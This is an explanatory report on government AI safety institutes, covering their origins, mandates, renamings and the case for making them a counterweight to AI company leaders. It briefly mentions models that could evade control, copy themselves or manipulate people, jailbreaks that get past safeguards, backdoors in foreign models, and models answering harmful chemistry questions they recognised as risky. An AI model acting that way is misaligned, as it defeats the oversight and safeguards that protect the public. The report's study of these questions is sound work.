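# AI safety institutes and the proposal to strengthen them as a counterweight to technology company leaders

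## What AI safety institutes are and how they began

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests the most advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments have since followed. Their names differ, and some no longer include "safety", but their basic work is similar. Government specialists get access to a powerful model, often before its public release, and try to find out what harm it could do. Most institutes have no power to demand a model from a company or to stop its release.

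In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, let the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), examine its GPT-5 model before launch. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed all of them before release, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA. OpenAI had shared the model voluntarily. If AISI's scientists had thought the fixes inadequate, they could have told OpenAI and warned ministers, but OpenAI could still have launched the model.

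GPT-5 was at that point a *frontier model*, which means a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Models drop out of this category as better ones appear. In Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes* (2023), Marc Warner, the chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, put the cost of training such models at hundreds of millions of pounds, if not billions. Few companies can pay that, so a government can cover a good part of the frontier through agreements with a handful of firms, which it could not do with ordinary software.

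An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The simplest kind is an exam in which testers ask a model hundreds of questions and a program scores the answers. Harder evaluations give the model a task to carry out. For a test named Zero Energy, AISI's staff spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated computer network for a fictional company with sensitive research, and then had AI models attack it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra finished the task in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI ran the test without the safeguards that normally keep a model from assisting in attacks, and with no human defenders on the network. The result therefore measures raw capability, and an ordinary subscriber might not be able to get the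 same help from the product.

*Safeguards* are measures a developer adds to prevent a model from being misused or behaving harmfully. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* describes two kinds in Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model from autumn 2026. Google designed Argon to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also built systems that monitor the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is going beyond what the user asked for. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a user past safeguards, and testers at the institutes spend much of their time looking for jailbreaks. Finding and closing a dozen gaps, as happened with GPT-5, is useful, but nobody knows how many the testers missed.

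*Pre-deployment testing* is evaluation of a model by an outside body before the developer releases it. The timing matters because nobody relies on the model yet and because some releases can't be reversed. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy. AISI also tests models after release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes this work as helping companies make risk-aware decisions about deployment. The companies, not AISI, make those decisions.

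### From a taskforce to a family of institutes

Britain moved first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products.) The announcement was about industry as much as danger, since the money was meant to help the country build and adopt safe AI. Ministers renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and later turned it into the AI Safety Institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that observers usually credit Britain with the idea of such institutes.

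The British government unveiled the institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments at the summit signed the Bletchley Declaration, which singled out the most capable general-purpose models as a source of risk. They were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that might not act as people intended.

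Sifted, which covers European start-ups, called the plan for a British and an American institute the most concrete result of the summit, and reported that neither would have direct rule-making power. Elon Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI that year, cautioned governments against rules that would hold back the benefits of AI, but he liked the idea of an "independent referee" that could watch the leading companies and at least raise the alarm. The two governments then built roughly that, with institutes that could raise concerns about companies but not penalize them.

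Nathan Benaich, the founder of the investment firm Air Street Capital, was less impressed. He thought a narrow focus on extreme risk could concentrate power in a few large companies and shut out open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. Supporters of stronger institutes now want them to do the opposite and limit what a few large companies can do.

The British institute grew quickly. By February 2024 it had brought in 23 researchers and begun pre-deployment testing, according to the AI Security Institute's own work log. Its American counterpart was much smaller, with about $10 million in funding and around a dozen staff. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models together and to share research and staff. Late that year they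 published their first joint pre-deployment tests, which covered OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the AI company Anthropic.

Other governments had started to copy the arrangement before the second summit, which met in Seoul in May 2024. Japan set up an institute in February, the European Union launched its AI Office early in the year, and in April Canada promised C$50 million for an institute of its own. At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to link their institutes' work, which led to an international network. Singapore designated an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, as its institute the same month.

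By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or a similar body: Britain, the United States, Japan, the European Union, Singapore, Canada and France. This count is generous, because Singapore had first funded its centre in 2022 for other work, Canada had given no public update on its institute, and the European Union's office was a regulator. The list has since grown, and in May 2026 AISI announced an agreement with an Australian AI Safety Institute to collaborate on evaluation methods.

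The two founding institutes have since changed their names. British Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The newest name matches the language of President Donald Trump, who began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

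### What the first institutes had in common

Araujo and colleagues treated the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" and found that all three were technical government bodies with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work centred on evaluations, but also included safety research, technical standards, and cooperation between governments and companies.

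The first feature is that the institutes were part of the state but also small and full of specialists, a rare combination in government. The British institute belonged to the science and technology department, the American one to the Department of Commerce through NIST, and the Japanese one to an agency under the economy ministry. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, a prominent safety researcher. Araujo and colleagues think government status probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since a company that refuses a request may later face a legal demand. It may also have given them sensitive information that private testers could not get.

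In 2024 this description fitted Britain better than the others. Only the British institute had by then published significant results from concrete evaluations, covering four questions:

- whether models could help with cyberattacks
- whether they could supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that might serve harmful ends
- whether they could take long sequences of actions on their own in ways that people would find hard to control
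- whether users could get round their safeguards

At that stage, only one of the three "first wave" institutes was a working laboratory. The American institute had detailed plans. Japan's had announced that it would not do its own research and development, and it planned to use evaluations from partners abroad.

Governments deliberately gave the institutes a narrow mandate. They left most questions about AI, such as its use in hospitals or schools, to the departments already responsible for those fields, and gave the institutes the one problem that seemed to need constant expert attention. Some critics thought the mandate was too narrow and wanted more attention to bias and fairness, or to innovation and national competitiveness.

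Araujo and colleagues present the institutes' lack of legal powers partly as an advantage. An agency that can forbid things needs procedures and appeals, and it attracts political fights. Without such powers, the institutes could stay small and move fast. This seems to explain how AISI started testing within months. However, the institutes saw only the models that companies were willing to show them. An agency can combine testing with legal power. The European Union's AI Office has a unit for AI safety and plans for evaluations, and it also enforces the EU's AI law, which is why the three researchers put it in a separate category.

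All of this describes the situation in 2024. Both founding bodies still have the first feature. CAISI remains part of NIST, and the AI Security Institute is a directorate of the British science and technology department with more than 100 technical staff.

The second holds less well, at least in Washington. Carvao (2025), in *Safety Secure Innovation*, saw the emphasis move from safety to secure innovation when the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the 2025 renaming. NIST now describes CAISI as industry's main contact in the federal government for testing. It still evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but its tasks also include assessing the AI of America's adversaries and resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The British change looks shallower, since the AI Security Institute still lists alignment (whether AI systems behave as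 people intend) and control (how to oversee them if they do not) among its research areas.

The third feature remains in both countries. CAISI works through voluntary agreements and standards. AISI also depends on voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5.1 model without giving it to AISI first. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the company had never before bypassed the British testers. The decision was not AISI's, and it may not have been Anthropic's alone, because the White House had reportedly become involved by then in what British testers could see.

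Anthropic had been far more forthcoming five months earlier, in April 2026, when it withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the general public but gave AISI access. The company feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. No other government body outside the United States got the same access, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. The voluntary system worked well here because Anthropic chose to be careful. Google also set its own terms for Gemini 4 Argon, which it released first to vetted cybersecurity experts. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was testing that model in October 2026, also under a voluntary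 agreement.

Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, told News Times that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework". Some people would go further and give the institutes enough knowledge and power to act as a counterweight, limiting what a few company leaders, especially the least cautious, can decide alone. Whether an institute could do that depends on its mandate, its funding, whether it gets access to models in time, how independent it is of ministers and companies, and what it is allowed to do when a model fails a test.

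## What governments ask the institutes to do

A *mandate* is the list of tasks a government gives a public body, along with the limits on them. Legislatures usually write a regulator's mandate into law, but most AI safety institutes have a looser one, based on a founding document, a page on a ministry's website and the minister's later statements. In February 2025, for instance, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including those whose weights anyone can download. Kyle (2025) reported the instruction in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the member of Parliament who chairs the Commons science committee. The instruction required no vote, and a successor could reverse it with another letter.

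### Five tasks

The institutes test models, do research, write standards, advise their governments and cooperate with each other. One team often does several of these tasks at once, but each task has a different output.

Testing yields a finding about a particular model. In the United States, CAISI leads the government's unclassified evaluations, and NIST tells it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The word "demonstrable" seems meant to exclude speculative risks, though someone still has to decide which risks those are.

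Research produces knowledge that outlasts any one model. AISI ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published the results in *Science*. It also funds outside research through more than £15 million in grants.

Standards are methods that other people can follow. By early December 2026 CAISSI had published a draft guide to measuring *uplift*, how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. According to NIST, the public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027. The guide will be voluntary, but if many testers follow it, their results will be much easier to compare. AISI has had a similar influence by giving away its testing software, Inspect. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) think it could become the standard tool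 for the whole industry.

Governments ask the institutes to turn test results into advice that ministers can use. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A minister can use this gap as a rough estimate of how long a company delays the spread of dangerous abilities by keeping a model behind its own safeguards. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the institutes as a "bridge" between scientific assessment and policy, and argues that governments need one because companies' own evaluations are not enough for proper oversight.

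The institutes cooperate internationally mostly through joint tests and shared methods. The network that grew out of the Seoul summit has published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems. It began as a network of "AI Safety Institutes" but has also dropped "safety" from its name, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

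### How an institute differs from its neighbours

A regulator makes or enforces binding rules. A medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market if its trial results are bad, whereas an institute with equally bad results can only report them. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, writes technical specifications that companies adopt by choice or because a contract or law refers to them. It doesn't normally investigate particular products. A private evaluator, such as the London firm Apollo Research, does investigate particular models, and its tests can closely resemble AISI's. But it lacks government backing and AISI's working ties to the intelligence and defence agencies.

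Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose combining several of these roles for critical infrastructure. AISI would help set the requirements for testing AI in places like power grids, the UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that met them, and those firms would do the testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri admit that this goes beyond AISI's present remit as a security research body and would need a deliberate political decision.

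### Ten mandates side by side

The table below follows the British and American bodies' current descriptions of their work. For the others, it gives the role each government assigned when it set up the body, and their work may have changed since.

| Jurisdiction | Body and home department | Main tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests frontier models before and after release; researches safeguards, alignment and control; briefs British and allied policymakers; funds outside research |
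| United States | CAISSI, part of NIST in the Department of Commerce | Tests American and foreign models for national security risks; drafts guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards; tracks international competition; guards American firms against foreign regulation |
| European Union | AI Office, part of the European Commission | Evaluates general-purpose models; supports codes of practice; enforces the EU's AI law for such models |
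| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in the Information-technology Promotion Agency under the economy ministry | Writes guides to evaluation; coordinates ministries; works on standards with partners abroad |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state research institute (ETRI) under the Ministry of Science and ICT | Evaluates AI systems; researches safety techniques and policy; cooperates abroad |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at the Digital Trust Centre of Nanyang Technological University, with backing from the government's digital agency | Researches testing methods, safer model design and ways to check AI-generated content |
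| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the federal innovation department | Funds academic research; runs projects on government priorities; cooperates abroad |
| France | INESIA, a federation of existing public bodies under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry | Analyses national security risks; evaluates reliability; supports the application of AI rules |
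| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Coordinates university research on matters such as bias and deepfakes |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Monitors and tests for emerging risks; advises on gaps in existing law; cooperates abroad |

Lists of institutes vary with the definition. In November 2025, Opinio Juris counted eight, excluding the EU's office. A year later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri said ten countries besides Britain had similar organizations.

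Most of these bodies belong to ministries for science, industry or the economy, and France is the only one of the ten to give a security body a leading part. The ministers in charge therefore usually also have to attract AI companies and encourage people to use their products. The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both the British institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. Under that agreement, a different government unit would work with the company on using AI in public services.

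The mandates also differ in how much they involve frontier models. The British, American and EU bodies focus on testing the most capable models. Several of the others exist mainly to fund research, coordinate ministries or write guidance, which is useful but gives them little influence over a company about to release a new model. If the institutes are to counterbalance a handful of company leaders, two or three of the ten will have to do most of the work.

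### Two hard cases

Araujo and colleagues distinguish the EU's AI Office from the first institutes because it enforces the law as well as testing models. That distinction made sense in a description of the first institutes, but it is awkward as a general rule. If legal powers disqualified a body, AISI would stop being a safety institute once it gained the power to block a release. It seems better to classify bodies by function. The part of the AI Office that tests advanced models and studies their risks is a safety institute inside a regulator.

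CAISI is harder to classify because some of its tasks have different aims. Much of its mandate is ordinary institute work, such as developing test methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. It also looks for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in the AI systems of America's adversaries. This is safety work even though the motive is partly rivalry, because a backdoor in a widely used model would be dangerous.

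But besides resisting foreign regulation, CAISSI has to assess the state of international competition in AI and help secure American "dominance" of international standards. In March 2026 the centre's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, was listed to present its focus areas to NIST's advisory committee. As NIST (2026) set them out, there were five:

- spreading the use of AI through the American economy
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI
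- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only the fourth comes close to addressing the harm an American model might do to the public, and even that one assumes the model will be deployed.

CAISSI's tasks can conflict. Suppose it finds that a leading American model gives real help to someone building a chemical weapon. Its first task is to establish this as clearly as it can. But the finding would also give a foreign government strong evidence for regulating the model, and CAISSI is supposed to resist such regulation when it is burdensome and unnecessary. The American government once combined similar jobs in the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split up the commission in 1974, largely for that reason.

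CAISI is still a safety institute if judged by the work of its technical staff. Two of the models it publicly assessed in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, are Chinese, and testing them creates no conflict between its duties. The conflict arises when it tests American models, whose makers are the companies a counterweight would have to restrain.

### Which changes of name were changes of work

Many languages do not distinguish safety from security as English does; Chinese, for example, uses *ānquán* for both. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* explains that safety covers harm in general, including harm from a faulty machine, while security usually implies an attacker. Taken literally, the British institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 should have removed from its work the risk of a model going wrong without an attacker.

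The AI Security Institute still studies whether models could copy themselves, manipulate people or evade control. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute also works on keeping society resilient as AI spreads, which is a broader task than "security" suggests.

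Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle (2025) added in a written statement that the new name better fitted priorities the team had always had. These claims are mostly right, but the institute did gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose first subjects included the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. It also moved closer to the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and the government ruled out bias and freedom of speech as subjects for it. Whether ruling these out narrowed the institute's work depends on how one reads its original mandate. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document, called for "technical and sociotechnical expertise", and sociotechnical expertise normally includes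 studying how a technology's effects differ between groups of people.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute in June 2025, complaining that censorship and regulation had been passed off as national security. The language changed more than the work did, and FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the institute's main role as "more or less the same". But the emphasis on innovation and foreign rivals was new and remains in the mandate, so the job did change somewhat.

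The renaming of autumn 2026 is the clearest case of a change in label alone. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same statutory definition as the old one. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the order's definition could cover a spam filter. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which could eventually matter more than the name.

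The Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* page describes the department's response as an update to its communications. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* page uses the centre's previous name. Its sentence on the centre's purpose matches today's official one except for the names and the use of "AI" where the government now writes "SI".

At least one project of the kind the American institute's founders had in mind has continued under all three of the institute's names. The institute announced a partnership with the data company Scale AI in February 2025, while it was still the AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the partnership's first test, DualChem, which Scale released in October 2026. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose,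 written so that the harmful use is not obvious. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they had recognized that a question might have a harmful use.

A bigger change came without a new name. In August 2026, a month before Trump's order, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The same article says that officials there have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The draft guide on uplift shows that the centre still publishes some material, but guidance on how to test is no substitute for results.

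### How wide "safety" should be

The best-known critic of the narrow mandate is the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organization that studies the effects of data and AI on society. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, responded to the renaming of Britain's AI safety institute in a statement quoted in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. He accepted that governments must deal with threats to national security, but was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the government institute's scope. He also pointed to AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. The government had earlier committed to tackling a range of such harms through that institute, he said, and it was now unclear who would do it.

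The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) had argued, nine months before the renaming, that a model's safety depends on the context in which it is used. People who test a new drug have a good idea of who will take it and for what, but people who test a general-purpose model don't know whether it will end up in a homework app or a benefits office, and the harm depends a great deal on which. AISI could therefore test a model thoroughly and still learn little about the products built on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to work with the regulators of particular sectors, to test products where people use them, and to look at systems well behind the frontier. In another analysis, it warned that older systems can cause unexpected harm when people put them to new uses.

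In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* described harm from AI systems that profile prisoners in ways that fall disproportionately on Black and minority ethnic people, flag workers for discipline without good reason, and scan faces in public without consent. A prison doesn't need a frontier model to profile prisoners this way, and testing for biological weapons would not reveal the harm.

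The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more concerned about the work the renamed institute was being drawn into than about what it would leave out. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security, where the models' vulnerability to cyberattack could itself be a threat.

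The government replied that others were already working on bias. Kyle's letter named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds work on discrimination in AI, and the science department's efforts to help organizations adopt AI responsibly. A more general reply is that the institutes are small. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to take on some new work, but they call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. For example, they don't want it to lead the use of AI in the public sector. People who can build a simulated company network and watch a model break into it are rare. They also aren't obviously the right people to examine how a prison sorts its inmates, which calls for lawyers, statisticians and someone who knows prisons.

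The argument from size is a good reason for AISI not to do this work, but it doesn't show that anyone else is doing it. The committee found that many regulators deal with some of the harms of AI but no single body coordinates them, which is damaging to the government. A narrow institute is a sensible part of a larger system, but 19 months after the renaming Britain still had not built the rest of that system. India's institute, which does research on bias and deepfakes, shows that a government can choose a wider remit, though coordinating university research is a much lighter task than breaking into frontier models before a release deadline.

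How broadly governments define "safety" also affects whether the institutes can act as a counterweight. A few companies gaining too much power would be a structural harm of the kind the Ada Lovelace Institute wants governments to take seriously, but AISI does not list it among its research areas. Under its present mandate, AISI can restrain a company's leaders only when their models turn out to be dangerous, so it would have nothing to report if a chief executive gained enormous influence through a model that passed every test.

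## The argument for a counterweight to company leaders

An institute that acted as a *counterweight* would limit what company leaders can decide alone. A chief executive would still choose what to build and when to sell it, but within limits that someone outside the company could check and enforce.

The idea has a precedent in economics. In *American Capitalism* (1952), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the giant corporations of the day, many of which had only a handful of competitors, were restrained by *countervailing power* from the other side of the market. A small garage had to accept the tyre maker's price, but a chain as big as Sears could bargain, and a union could do the same for steelworkers. Galbraith didn't think such power always appeared by itself, and wanted the government to help weak groups build it, as American labour law had helped the unions.

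The economist George Stigler objected that two powerful organizations might share the profits and leave the public no better off. The worry is reasonable for AI too, because testers and companies that depend on each other may come to want the same things. An institute also starts with less bargaining power than a union or a chain store, because it can't strike or switch suppliers. It has only the power the government lends it and the publicity its findings attract.

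Other remedies for concentrated power work differently. Antitrust law breaks up companies or blocks mergers, which changes the number of developers without making any of them more careful. Public ownership gives the leaders' job to officials, who could then also decide alone. A ban takes the decision away from everyone, and it is easier to explain than a counterweight. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects "ban superintelligence" to become the rallying cry after the next serious AI accident because it is so easy to explain.

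The argument for giving institutes this role has no single author, but it needs roughly five premises:

1. A few company leaders make the decisions that shape advanced AI.
2. Competition pulls cautious developers towards the behaviour of the least cautious.
3. The risks fall on people who have no say in those decisions.
4. A public body with expertise, access to models and legal powers can hold every developer to a common minimum of safety.
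5. Such a body would be more accountable than the leaders it restrains.

The argument combines two complaints. The first is about legitimacy, since nobody chose these leaders and their decisions endanger other people. The second is about competition, and it would apply even if every chief executive were wise and kind. An institute's ability to answer either complaint depends on the last two premises, which the following sections examine.

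OpenAI, itself an AI company, has come closest to making the whole case. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for federal law, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces with a commentary. OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". It wanted Congress to make the American institute the government's main evaluator of frontier models, but without the power to block a release. Khan replied that lawmakers would have to develop their own policies, since merely ratifying what companies propose would hardly be democratic.

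### Who makes the decisions

In November 2025 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one."

Altman has made similar concessions for years. In 2023 he and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that people should democratically decide the limits and goals of very powerful AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. In September 2026 he warned that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used such a system to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has also called for elected governments to shape AI.

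These statements are weaker evidence than they look, because a chief executive who worries publicly about having too much power also advertises how powerful the product is. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* pointed out that Altman's principles of April 2026 offered a choice between a few companies holding power and the public having access to AI. The principles left out the option of a market with many competing providers, so OpenAI could stay at the centre and still describe itself as spreading power.

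*The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* (Nemitz, 2026) compares OpenAI's language with its lobbying. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers submit safety plans and face liability for catastrophes, and the governor vetoed it. Nemitz also cites an investigation that found OpenAI and other large companies had helped weaken the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company may have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, but if it helps defeat rules it would have had to follow, it has more influence over those rules than an ordinary citizen has.

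The leaders' actual decisions are better evidence. Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview, and Google chose who got Gemini 4 Argon first. Khan puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and of the societies that govern it. If so, it matters a good deal that so few people make the choices about building it. In 2024, "Big Tech" decided whether an AI system was safe and no one else had a veto, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024).

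One objection is that chief executives already answer to investors, boards, employees and customers, and each of these groups has influenced their decisions at some point.

Employees have probably done the most to check company leaders. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that several senior people left OpenAI in May 2024, one of them complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then had to reassure the public. Companies also compete for a small pool of researchers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this account in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and mostly likes the tactic, though he suspects that some recruits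 name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked Washington to create international tools for deliberately slowing AI development if AI began to advance beyond human control, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Employees have the most leverage over company leaders, and those who signed evidently didn't think it was enough.

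Boards have a mixed record of restraining company leaders. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but took him back within days, after investors and most of the staff sided with him. Investors and staff can therefore also oppose a board that wants to restrain a leader. OpenAI later planned to change its structure, but kept its nonprofit in control of the business after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general are public officials with legal powers, so this case supports the argument for a counterweight more than it undermines it.

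Axios reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, reached roughly frontier-level performance in July 2026, so a few Americans no longer make all the decisions. More people now make them, but the public still isn't included. It seems that a few leaders make the most important decisions under real constraints, and that most of those constraints come from people who own, work for or buy from their companies.

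### Whether competition punishes caution

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom" on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the standard formal model of this race.

In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's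 success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the rival can win by choosing anything below 0.4. A level just below 0.4 gives the rival almost a 40% chance of success, while losing gives it nothing, so it cuts its safety. The leader anticipates this and cuts its own safety. The undercutting continues until the leader reaches 0.2, when the rival would need a safety level below zero to win. The leader then wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

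In general, if the leader's safety is *s*, its lead is Δ and enmity is *e*, the rival can get just under *s* − Δ by undercutting, or (1 − *e*)*s* by letting the leader win. The rival does better by undercutting only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller. With enmity of 0.5, the same lead of 0.2 would let the leader choose 0.4.

The original model has no regulator, but adding one is easy. Suppose a public body can hold both teams to a minimum safety level of 0.5. The rival can't go below 0.5, so the leader can choose 0.7 and still win (counting a tie as a win for the leader). The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 30%. The leader ends up safer than the rule requires because its lead lets it take extra precautions without losing.

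If the minimum binds only the leader, the leader has to choose at least 0.5 and the rival wins with a level of precautions just under 0.3, which is still a little safer than having no rule. But a weaker rule can be worse than none. If the leader's minimum is 0.3, a rival wins with almost no precautions. In this example, any leader-only minimum between 0.2 and 0.4 raises the risk.

| Rule | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
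| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| Minimum of 0.5 for both | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the leader only | Rival | Just under 0.3 | Just over 70% |
| Minimum of 0.3 for the leader only | Rival | Just under 0.1 | Just over 90% |

A voluntary system resembles a rule that binds only the willing, so the argument for a counterweight depends heavily on the minimum being common to all companies. The example also suggests why a leading company might ask for regulation without being altruistic or deceptive. Its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.7 under a common minimum but falls to zero under a rule that binds it alone. The common minimum works only if someone can measure safety properly. If the rival could pass the test with a true safety level of 0.3, the leader could sustain a level of only 0.5.

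These numbers rest on strong assumptions and do not estimate a real risk. In the model, there is one race with one winner, every team chooses its level of safety once, and each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. *Racing to the Precipice* also gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this makes the disaster affect all teams equally. In reality, several companies have been at the frontier for years, and they watch and respond to each other. Some safety work also improves the product, since customers want an AI model that does what they ask.

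Armstrong and colleagues concluded that adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity between teams is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster with public information is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. This suggests that breaking up the big developers could make AI less safe. They also concluded that information raises the risk. Two teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, face a 50% chance of disaster. On that finding alone, an institute that published what each model could do might increase the danger.

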